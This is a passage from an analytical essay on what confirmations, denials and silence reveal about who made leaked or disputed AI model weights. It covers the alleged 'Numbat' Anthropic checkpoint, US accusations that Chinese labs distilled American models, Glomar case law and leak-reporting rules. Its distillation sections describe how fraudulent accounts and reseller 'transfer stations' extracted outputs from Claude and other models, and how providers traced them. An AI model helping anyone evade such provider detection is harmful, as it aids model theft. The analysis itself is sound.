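| Unknown, with the two habits above equally likely | 0.85 | 0.60 | about 1.4 | 59% |
| Denies 10% of false rumours and confirms 60% of true ones | 0.40 | 0.90 | about 0.44 | 31% |

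An observer often does not know whether a firm usually denies false rumours or never comments. In the third row, the observer considers the two equally likely. Silence then raises the probability only to 59%, so this uncertainty removes most of its value as evidence.

The last row describes a firm that usually admits real leaks but does not bother to deny silly stories. Its silence is evidence that the rumour is false, although many people would expect a firm with nothing to hide to speak up.

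The ratio also changes over time. Suppose the firm in the first row needs several days to investigate, and by the end of the first day it has denied only 10% of false rumours and confirmed 5% of true ones. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so a news report that evening that the company "has not denied" the story adds almost no evidence that the story is true.

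An observer also has to know that the firm was silent. Baptista asked DeepSeek a question and got no answer, so its silence is documented. Finding no statement in a web search is weaker evidence of silence, because perhaps nobody asked the firm, or it may have answered somewhere else.

### Numbat, an alleged Anthropic checkpoint

By early November 2026, an anonymous Hugging Face account had posted what it claimed were the weights of an unreleased Anthropic model. In the description of the repository, *numbat*, burner22 calls the model a checkpoint from Anthropic's "next Mythos-class training run". Mythos is Anthropic's most capable line of models. The checkpoint supposedly has about 14 trillion weights and 1,224 experts, and uses 49 of the experts for each token. The files total 7.72 terabytes in 772 parts. 新智元 announced the leak in a headline on 3 November, but said in the article that nobody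 had independently verified that the weights were Anthropic's.

burner22 offers four reasons to believe the claim. The first is the name. In March, Anthropic had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which contained the comment "Remove this section when we launch numbat", as gu-log's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) noted the next day. *Inside Claude Code* also listed Numbat among the models named in the code. Anyone who had read the coverage could therefore have used the name for a fake. It is much weaker evidence than the internal name that Fynn found in Cursor's traffic, which had not been public.

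The second reason is that the architecture matches what people would expect of such a model, but a hoaxer would have chosen it for that reason. Hunter Alpha's size and context length similarly made it seem like DeepSeek V4. Outsiders have no published Mythos weights to compare the architecture with.

The other two reasons burner22 gives are that the compressed numbers decode correctly and that the file sizes match the index entries. Random numbers saved with ordinary software would pass both checks, because the checks test whether the files follow the format, not whether anyone trained the model.

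The upload's size is weak evidence that the model is real, because people have posted enormous models that contain nothing. According to the description of one, *leviathan-19t*, Hugging Face calculates a model's size from its file headers, which list the dimensions of each block of numbers, without reading the numbers themselves. That upload declares 19 trillion weights, breaking the record of 16.5 trillion set by an earlier empty model. Such uploads can also take up little storage. When Anuragog311 complained in *🚩 Report* that an upload was wasting thousands of gigabytes, its maker replied that the files appeared to total nearly 10 terabytes but took up only 28 megabytes, because they were all zeros and Hugging Face stores repeated data only once. Random numbers would not shrink this way unless the hoaxer reused the same ones throughout.

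Numbat's figures are reasonably consistent. Hugging Face lists the model at 6.8 trillion weights, about half the 14 trillion that burner22 claims, probably because the files pack two 4-bit weights into each byte and the site counts each byte as one weight. With the scaling numbers that the format needs, each weight takes about 4.5 bits, so 14 trillion weights would take about 7.9 terabytes, close to the actual size.

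burner22's explanation of the format is less convincing. The account says that Anthropic's evaluation team compresses checkpoints into NVFP4 so that it can test them on a small number of Trainium2 chips. Nvidia designed NVFP4 for its own chips, whereas Trainium2 is Amazon's. Software could convert the numbers, so the story is not impossible, but a team that used Amazon's chips would have had little reason to choose Nvidia's format.

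### How to test whether anyone trained Numbat

Outsiders can check whether the weights are random without downloading all 7.72 terabytes. The index lists which blocks of numbers each of the 772 parts contains, and no part is larger than about 10.6 gigabytes, so a tester could download one or two and examine them on an ordinary computer.

Embeddings can help distinguish a trained model from a random one. Related words such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" usually have similar embeddings in a trained model. In a random model with 8,192 numbers per token, the cosine similarity between any two embeddings would typically be only about 1 ÷ √8,192, or 0.011, whatever the words meant.

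A tester could also examine the singular values of the large weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches lists of numbers in different directions. If a matrix has n rows and m columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, its largest singular value is about s × (√n + √m). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, that is about 2.56, and the other values are spread smoothly below it. Training usually produces a few values far above this limit. If block after block had no such values and the embeddings had no connection to meaning, the weights would almost certainly be untrained.

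The most direct test is to run the model on ordinary text and measure its loss. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, an untrained model would have a loss of about 11.8. If the model has completed 1.83 million of a planned 1.96 million training steps, as burner22 claims, its loss should be far lower. Holding the whole model in memory would take dozens of expensive chips, but a tester could run it slowly on a few paragraphs by loading one layer at a time from disk.

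These tests could expose a crude fake, but they could not show that Anthropic had made the model. A more careful hoaxer might have assembled it from the weights of a published model. Fingerprinting might then reveal the source, but if it found no match, investigators would have a trained model of unknown origin. Only Anthropic has the checkpoints that could show whether it made the model. Its engineers would hardly need them to reject a fake, because they would already know whether Numbat had 114 layers and 1,224 experts.

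### What Anthropic's silence would mean

Neither burner22 nor 新智元 mentions a comment from Anthropic about the files, and 新智元 does not say that it asked for one, so there is not enough evidence to conclude that Anthropic refused to answer. If a journalist had asked and received no reply, Anthropic's record would be the best guide to what the silence meant.

Anthropic had confirmed two leaks in March. After outsiders found draft documents in a publicly accessible data store, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was developing a model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". Five days later, when Claude Code's source code leaked, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic admitted releasing "some internal source code" and called it a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach".

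That record resembles the last row of the table, in which silence is evidence against a rumour. If Anthropic would confirm 60% of real leaks and deny 10% of false ones, its silence would lower an initial 1% chance that Numbat was genuine to about 0.4%. But both confirmations concerned material that Anthropic had exposed through its own mistakes, so a denial would have been pointless. It might be much less open about stolen weights, especially if it was still looking for the thief. Anyone who thinks so should use a ratio closer to 1.

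A takedown notice would be more informative than a press statement. Anthropic quickly demanded the removal of copied Claude Code files from GitHub, and the weights of an unreleased model would be far more valuable to a competitor. If Numbat were genuine, Anthropic would have a strong reason to get the files removed even if it told journalists nothing. If the files were still online months later with no sign of a demand, that would be strong evidence against burner22's claim. Their removal would be weaker evidence for the claim, because Hugging Face might delete a hoax without being asked, and Anthropic might object to a fake that used its name.

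## Why governments confirm, deny or refuse to comment

A government has more reasons than a company to hide what it knows about a model, and courts often let it do so. So far governments have argued mostly about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In 2026 the United States accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models, and China rejected the accusation. Outsiders could check very little of what either government said, because the main evidence was in American companies' private logs.

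### Why the accuser holds the evidence

Comparing weights can expose copying but not distillation, because a distilled model gets only text from its teacher. It starts with its own weights, and training adjusts them to make the teacher's answers more likely. Very different weights can produce similar answers, so the two models' weights need not be alike, and the models may not even have the same number of layers. In the American cases, outsiders could not have compared the weights anyway, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep those of their main models secret.

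A student model may pick up its teacher's phrasing and mistakes, but any model trained on web pages that quote the teacher may do the same. Private records are better evidence, because the student's developer knows what text it trained on and the teacher's developer knows what prompts each account sent. An accused company has little reason to disclose its training data, so the case usually depends on the accuser's logs.

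### What the American companies reported

OpenAI made the first well-known accusation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, but did not publish that evidence. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had seen people they believed were connected to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024.

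Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) made a much more detailed accusation. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It traced them partly through metadata, which is information about a request other than its text, such as its time and origin.

| Developer | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it traced the accounts |
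|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three, but it accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly 80%.

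In September Anthropic made a different kind of accusation, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Anthropic said Moonshot had forwarded some requests from users of its chatbot, Kimi, to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. Over ten days, 5,380 accounts had forwarded nearly 300,000 requests. Anthropic said Moonshot had also kept at least some of the exchanges for training, and that DeepSeek had done something similar. ThePrint adds that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

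At that peak, each Alibaba account would have sent up to about 850 requests a day, a conspicuous number. The accounts attributed to Moonshot sent fewer than six a day each, no more than an ordinary customer might. Anthropic could have linked these accounts only through something they had in common, and outsiders have to trust its judgement of what that was.

Forwarding is easier to prove than distillation, because the same request should appear in two companies' records. In one of Anthropic's examples, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company gave Kimi internal code and working access credentials, which Moonshot passed to Claude. The engineer's employer could check whether anyone there had used Claude directly. A customer could also type a long random phrase into Kimi, tell Anthropic only the time they sent it, and ask for the phrase. If Anthropic could provide the phrase, it must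 have received the request, though this would not prove that anyone had trained on the reply.

### What the logs leave open

An accusation of distillation makes several claims at once, and the logs support some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Accuser's evidence | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain accounts sent the requests | The logs themselves | None, if the logs are genuine |
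| The accounts worked for the named company | IP addresses, payments and metadata | A reseller mixed several customers' requests |
| The company trained on the answers | Repetitive prompts that suit training, and their timing | Staff were testing Claude or using it to write code |
| This training explains much of the new model's ability | Very little | The company's own data and methods mattered more |

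An investigator might give the four claims probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier claims are true. The investigator should then be about 85% sure that the company trained on the answers, but only 42% sure that this explains much of the model's ability. These probabilities are invented, but the last one would be low on any reading of the published evidence.

The number of exchanges is not enough to confirm or refute that last claim. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled 300 million tokens, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion it trained its V3 model on. But a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to teach smaller models to reason.

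Anthropic also had an interest in how people read its figures. It sells Claude in competition with these companies and supports US restrictions on chip exports to China. In February it argued that progress by Chinese developers might wrongly suggest that the restrictions were failing, when that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. The logs are not enough evidence for so broad a claim. But Anthropic also had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, which a security-conscious company would have little reason to invent.

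Accusations by several American companies are not fully independent either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Sharing helps them trace a customer who spreads requests over several services, but one company's mistaken attribution may then reappear in another's statement.

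### Washington's accusations

The White House made its own accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent a memo to federal agencies. Lawfare quotes the memo as blaming foreign entities "principally based in China". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) opened with the phrase "China-backed actors", which is a stronger claim because a company can be based in a country without acting for its government.

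On 22 July, the week after Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, noted that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious that week, saying it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled K3 from OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The accusation is a little more credible because OpenAI had not made it when it had the chance in July.

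The most detailed government statement is an advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies list the American models each company targeted and the methods it used, including resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies also say Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3.

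Such detail makes an accusation more specific, but outsiders still cannot test it without the logs. Some of it also repeats Anthropic's earlier claims. In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and the advisory describes the same 24-hour switch. The agencies may have confirmed it from their own intelligence, but if they relied on Anthropic's logs, the advisory is not separate evidence of the switch.

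The dates also complicate the accusation. According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, DeepSeek's campaign supplied training data for V3 and R1, and its targets included Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so their outputs could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The accusation may be right about those versions, but its implications for the original R1 are much less clear.

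The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from direction by the government. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot said

DeepSeek gave its most informative reply before most of these accusations. In September 2025, *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 with the reviewers' comments and the researchers' answers. The researchers told the reviewers that they had not trained R1 to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained its base model, V3, on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not intentionally included synthetic text from OpenAI in the final phase of V3's pretraining.

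This denial is narrow. It covers only OpenAI, not Claude or Gemini, and only R1 and its base model, not anything DeepSeek trained later. The word "intentionally" also allows for text that the company collected without knowing its source. DeepSeek could therefore have told the reviewers the truth and still have done everything Anthropic alleged in 2026.

A false statement to a scientific journal could lead to a retraction, so the denial deserves somewhat more weight than a remark to a reporter. But the reviewers could not inspect the training data. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely certain that R1 had not used OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked without them. Those attempts don't depend on DeepSeek's honesty, and they make its denial plausible without proving it.

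DeepSeek has said little about the 2026 accusations. It did not answer Bloomberg's questions about forwarding, which 林 notes arrived outside working hours. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. Declining shows that the company received the question, but neither declining nor failing to answer confirms or denies the accusation.

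After Kratsios's accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xian wrote on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". The post was not a company statement. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes it as an employee's reply.

Xian's argument works against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs, because pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes far longer than two weeks. But a developer can add a few hundred thousand examples in the last stage of training within days, and Anthropic's account of MiniMax suggests that a company with accounts already in place can start collecting them almost at once. Anthropic also wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that one distillation case had involved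 its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is compatible with the US government's claim about K3. Xian's dates also don't rebut Anthropic's report of 3.4 million exchanges, which it published in February, months before Fable came out.

Several experts Shen quotes called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and said that copyright does not protect a model's output. They may be right about the law, but a company can distil a model whether or not this infringes anyone's rights.

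### What Beijing denied

China first responded in July by saying that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce then issued a fuller statement, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. CSET says in its introduction that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

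These two positions are consistent, since companies often distil their own models. But if evidence of distillation came out, the ministry could still argue that everybody does it.

The ministry answered the September advisory within a day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures. According to the article, the advisory contained no evidence. An embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

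The ministry could hardly have examined six companies' training records in a day. It may have asked the companies, but one that had hidden distillation from the public might also have hidden it from officials. The US Treasury secretary had spoken in July of possible sanctions, which gave the ministry reason to reject the accusation whether or not it was true. If the probability of a denial was 0.95 given a true accusation and 0.99 given a false one, the likelihood ratio is 0.96, so the denial is very weak evidence. The threat of countermeasures is more informative, but only about China's trade policy.

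### Neither confirm nor deny

The US government readily accuses others but often refuses to answer questions about its own activities. The usual reply, that an agency can "neither confirm nor deny" something, is known as a Glomar response after the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that the ship would mine the seabed. Reporters found out, and the CIA asked editors not to publish. The journalist Harriet Phillippi then requested the CIA's records of those conversations under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand government documents. The agency refused to say whether it had any.

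In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that refusing to confirm or deny that records exist could be lawful, but it required the CIA to explain publicly first, in as much detail as it safely could, why even admitting that the records existed would do harm. The judge could then examine secret explanations.

The CIA, like a firm that never comments on rumours, can avoid the unravelling argument only by using the formula even when it has no such records. In *Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981), another case about the ship, the same court observed that the CIA might still have secrets, or might want to conceal "the fact that it has nothing to hide". The government had by then admitted owning the ship, but the court still let it withhold the details.

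### Why official confirmation adds information

People who ask for secret records often argue that the secret is already out. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), a historian wanted records about Jesús de Galíndez, a critic of the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo who had disappeared in New York in 1956. The appeals court held that an earlier disclosure forces an agency to release information only if it meets three conditions:

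- The information requested must be as specific as the information already released.
- It must match the information already released.
- The earlier release must have been an official and documented disclosure.

Even accurate press reports fail the last condition. A statement by another part of the government may fail it too. In *Frugone v. CIA* (1999), the court ruled that letters from the federal personnel office did not oblige the CIA to say whether it had employed a man.

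Officials can still lose the protection by speaking publicly. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the CIA refused to say whether it had any records about drone strikes. The court rejected this refusal because public statements by the president and other senior officials had made the CIA's interest in the strikes obvious. The agency had to admit that it had records, although it could still argue for withholding them.

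In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. Journalists had widely reported that the prison was in Poland, and the European Court of Human Rights had concluded that he was held there, but the US government had never confirmed it. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could still keep the location secret, and that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA itself.

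The majority relied partly on what a confirmation would add to people's knowledge. A reporter with good sources may be wrong, whereas the CIA knows where it ran its prisons. Suppose a foreign government is already 95% sure of the location (odds of 19 to 1), and the CIA would be 500 times as likely to confirm a true report as a false one. A confirmation would raise the probability to 99.99%. That increase would matter little to a historian, but it could matter to a prosecutor who has to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt.

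The larger concern was trust. Foreign intelligence services work with the CIA because they expect it to keep their help secret. They can tolerate newspaper stories, which their governments can ignore or deny, but an American admission would break that promise and might force a government to respond to its own voters. Confirmation can therefore do damage even if it doesn't change what anyone believes.

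Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He argued that judges should not pretend not to know what everyone knows, and that the government might be avoiding embarrassment rather than protecting security. His objection is a reason to read these cases with caution, because judges give great weight to an agency's prediction of harm. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of what agencies fear than of how much the public would learn.

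The *Fitzgibbon* conditions also help show what an official has acknowledged about disputed weights. A general statement that an agency uses AI to find software flaws does not acknowledge any particular model. An official who says "the leaked file is ours" has acknowledged a particular model, but not how the agency trained it or who else helped.

### Research on claims and denials

Political scientists have asked similar questions about cyberattacks, whose makers can also hide. In *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace*, Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski (2018) study attackers who identify themselves, which they call voluntary attribution. They argue that a state is most likely to claim an attack when it wants to coerce an opponent, and that it will do so privately. The victim has to know whom to obey, but a public claim would make it harder for the victim to give in. Political groups outside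 government more often claim attacks publicly, to show what they can do and attract recruits. The evidence is a set of case narratives, which make the argument plausible but cannot show how common the pattern is. Private claims are especially hard to count because researchers learn only of those that leak.

In *#SorryNotSorry*, Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal (2021) ask why accused states so often neither confirm nor deny responsibility. They argue that a state may benefit from remaining a suspect. Rivals may overestimate its abilities and its willingness to use them, but have less reason to retaliate without an admission. A remark by Gary Samore, an adviser to President Obama, fits the argument. When an interviewer asked about Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged Iranian centrifuges, he said he was glad that Iran was having trouble with them, but did not say who was responsible.

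Nobody can observe the attacks that rivals decided not to make, so it is hard to test whether such ambiguity deters anyone. States may also refuse to comment out of habit or on legal advice. Brown and Fazal still give a good reason not to treat a refusal as a confession, since a state that had nothing to do with an attack may like others to suspect it.

Research on terrorism shows that false claims can be useful too. In *Lying About Terrorism* (2014), Erin Kearns, Brendan Conlon and Joseph Young note that more than half of terrorist attacks have no credible claim of responsibility. They describe how groups may claim attacks by others, blame attacks on their enemies, deny attacks that turned out badly, or stay silent. Aaron Hoffman (2010) studied attacks in Israel between 1968 and 2004 and found that groups claimed more of them when more rivals were competing for support. Max Abrahms and Justin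 Conrad (2017) found that groups were more likely to claim attacks on military targets than attacks on civilians, which tend to damage a group's reputation. In each case, whether a group claims an attack depends on the audience as well as on who carried it out.

Unlike terrorist groups, governments have courts and allies to answer to and a longer record to protect, so they may lie less readily. But the evidence on military and civilian targets has a parallel in AI, where a model that people admire will attract more claims than one that has helped someone commit a crime.

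### If a government's own weights appeared online

In the disputes over miqu, LLaMA, Pangu Pro MoE, Solar Open and Hunter Alpha, companies or their employees, not governments, commented on where the weights came from. Governments may have confirmed or denied owning leaked models in other cases, but these five offer no good precedent. Any prediction of what a government would do is therefore an inference from its behaviour in other matters.

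| Government's aim | Likely response if the weights are its own | Likely response if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect intelligence sources | No comment | No comment |
| Hide undeclared training | Denial or no comment | Denial |
| Deter rivals | A hint, or no comment | Possibly the same |
| Gain prestige | Confirmation | Occasionally a false claim |
| Shield a national firm | Denial | Denial |

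Governments would often stay quiet even about other countries' models to protect their sources. Suppose an intelligence agency had stolen an early checkpoint from a foreign laboratory. It could compare the checkpoint with an anonymous model file and learn almost for certain who had trained the model. If it announced the answer with confidence, the laboratory might realise that someone had broken in. The agency might prefer to say nothing, or to support its conclusion with weaker public evidence. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency knew the answer or was guessing.

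Undeclared training would matter if an agreement limited large training runs or required governments to report them. Suppose the limit were 10²⁵ operations and a leaked model used 200 billion weights for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training it on more than about 8.3 trillion tokens would have broken the limit. An inspector could read the number of weights from the file, but would still need to know whose model it was and how much text it was trained on. A confirmation would identify the owner, so a guilty government would have a strong motive to deny ownership. An innocent government would too, so inspectors would want access to computing centres and their records.

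Unlike a cyberattack, a model's weights let anyone who has them measure what the model does, so a government gains little deterrence by being vague about that model. It may gain more by leaving rivals unsure whether it has a better one. Confirming ownership could weaken deterrence if the model was disappointing, or if rivals could use the weights to prepare defences against it.

Prestige, however, gives governments a reason to claim a model, particularly if they want to show that their country can train advanced models without foreign help. A false claim might be safer for a government than it would have been for Xiaomi, because OpenRouter and the real developer could have exposed Xiaomi's. If another country's intelligence service had secretly trained the model, it could expose the false claim only by admitting that the model was its own. A claim to secret weights therefore needs stronger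 evidence than a claim to a commercial model. A checkpoint that nobody could have made from the leaked file would provide such evidence.

Governments may also speak for companies, as China's Commerce Ministry did for the six developers. A government that has promoted a company as a national champion would share its embarrassment if the company had copied its model, so it may defend the company without checking. A government could also blame a contractor for a model that one of its own agencies had ordered, much as Mensch blamed a customer's employee for the miqu leak. The contractor might have trained the weights, as the government said, but secrecy rules could prevent it from naming the agency that paid for them.

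## What firms gain and lose by confirming, denying or staying silent

A company usually cannot ask a court to protect its secrets as the CIA can, and its answer may have consequences within days. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may sue, and copies of the model file may spread while lawyers argue over the wording of its answer. These consequences affect how often firms tell the truth about a model, and therefore what outsiders can learn from an answer.

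### What each response costs

The table compares a firm whose weights have leaked with one that people have wrongly named as the developer.

| Response | Legal rights | Customers and investors | Security reputation | Regulation | Cost of being found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked firm confirms | Can openly demand removal and sue | May worry about what else has leaked | Suffers at once | Officials may ask questions | None, if the whole statement is true |
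| Leaked firm denies | Weakens any later claim to the file | Reassured for a while | Protected for a while | Possible penalties for a false statement | High |
| Leaked firm stays silent | Keeps its claim, but copies spread | Left with the rumour | Suffers if people believe the rumour | Any duty to report still applies | Moderate, mostly for the delay |
| Wrongly named firm denies | No effect | Reassured if they believe it | Protected if people believe it | Little effect | None |
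| Wrongly named firm stays silent | No effect | Left with the rumour | May suffer for another firm's leak | Little effect | None |
| Wrongly named firm claims the model | Gains no rights | May be impressed for a while | May take the blame for a leak | Possible fraud liability | High |

Denying ownership of a leaked file may hurt a firm most when it tries to have the file taken down. A takedown notice would contradict its public statement, and an uploader who fought the notice would quote the denial in court. Silence avoids this problem. Confirmation can strengthen the firm's position, because US trade secret law can make a company liable for using information that it had reason to know someone had obtained improperly. A rival that builds on the weights after their owner has publicly called them stolen cannot easily claim that it didn't know. However, the law protects only secrets that the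 owner has taken reasonable steps to guard, and a court may decide that a file on thousands of computers is no longer a secret.

The commercial cost of confirming depends on the model. Mensch could confirm miqu's origin at little cost, but a firm whose best current model leaked would have to tell paying customers that they could now run it without paying.

A wrongly named firm has less at stake and usually chooses between a denial and silence. It could also falsely claim the model. Xiaomi's shares rose after it claimed Hunter Alpha, which suggests that even a false claim might be profitable until the real developer exposed it.

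### When a lie pays

A firm that considers only its own expected profit will lie when

gain from the lie > probability of exposure × cost of exposure

A firm's gain from lying is how much more it gets than it would from its best honest option, which may be to say nothing. Suppose a false denial would save a firm $30 million in contracts, and exposure would cost it $200 million in lawsuits and lost business. The firm breaks even when the probability of exposure is 15%. If it sees a 10% chance that investigators will catch it, the expected cost is $20 million and the lie is worth telling. If it sees a 25% chance, the expected cost is $50 million and it does better to stay silent.

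Better fingerprints make exposure more likely, so denials are more informative even when nobody has tested the model in question. Suppose exposure would cost any firm $100 million, the gains from a false denial are spread evenly between zero and $50 million, and wrongly named firms deny it nine times out of ten.

| Probability of exposure | Smallest gain that makes lying worthwhile | Share of leaked firms that deny | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Probability that the firm made the weights, from 50% |
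|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | 80% | 0.89 | 47% |
| 25% | $25 million | 50% | 0.56 | 36% |
| 40% | $40 million | 20% | 0.22 | 18% |

Most firms whose model has leaked will deny it when exposure is unlikely, so a denial hardly changes the odds that the model is theirs. When exposure is likely, most of them stay silent, so a firm that does deny it is probably telling the truth. In this example, no firm whose model had leaked would lie if the chance of exposure were above 50%. Real firms would sometimes misjudge the risk, so a denial would never be quite conclusive.

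Fingerprints have this effect only if somebody has a reference copy. If the developer has never published its weights, the risk of exposure comes from customers, cloud providers and former employees. If 50 people know that a denial is false, and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

The risk also grows with time, because a published file remains available and researchers can test it again whenever they invent a better method. A 10% chance of exposure each year compounds to about 41% over five years. An executive who expects to leave next year may ignore that long-term risk and tell a lie that protects his own job but isn't worth the risk to the company.

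Better model fingerprinting may also change what firms lie about. Once anyone can check which base model a firm used, it has little reason to lie about that. But it may still lie about who leaked a file or whether it distilled another model, because comparing weights does not show either.

### Must a firm report leaked weights?

A legal duty to report a leak makes lying riskier for a company, because officials then have a report that may contradict its public statements. Three sets of rules cover the theft of weights from the most powerful models.

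| Rules | Must a firm report a leak of weights? | When? | To whom? | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | Only through anonymous, combined figures |
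| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Only if it causes the same kinds of harm | Within 72 hours | The state | Not from the report itself, which goes to the state |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Yes, if the breach is serious, even if nobody is hurt | Within five days of becoming aware | European AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Not normally, because the report is confidential |

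California's law applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign competitor could therefore steal a company's most valuable model, and the company would have no duty to tell the state. The injury might also come months later, when a stranger misuses the model, and the company might never learn that the theft led to it.

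Even when a report is required, the developer only has to give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

Two other parts of SB 53 may matter more to a firm considering lying. The law forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely said thieves had never accessed its most dangerous model might well break this rule. It is less clear that falsely saying "that file is not ours" would. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing safety incidents if they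 report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority, which makes exposure more likely.

The fines are small. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. If a false denial were worth $30 million to a developer, the fine alone would not deter it, even if the developer was certain to be caught.

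When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature on changes that would bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it does not yet bind anyone. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor said this period would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, which would give a firm some reason to delay that determination.

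The EU's rules on leaks are stricter, but they apply only to companies that agree to them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also report if they suspect this "with reasonable likelihood". They agree to look for incidents in press reports and social media posts, so they could not easily ignore a link to their own weights on 4chan.

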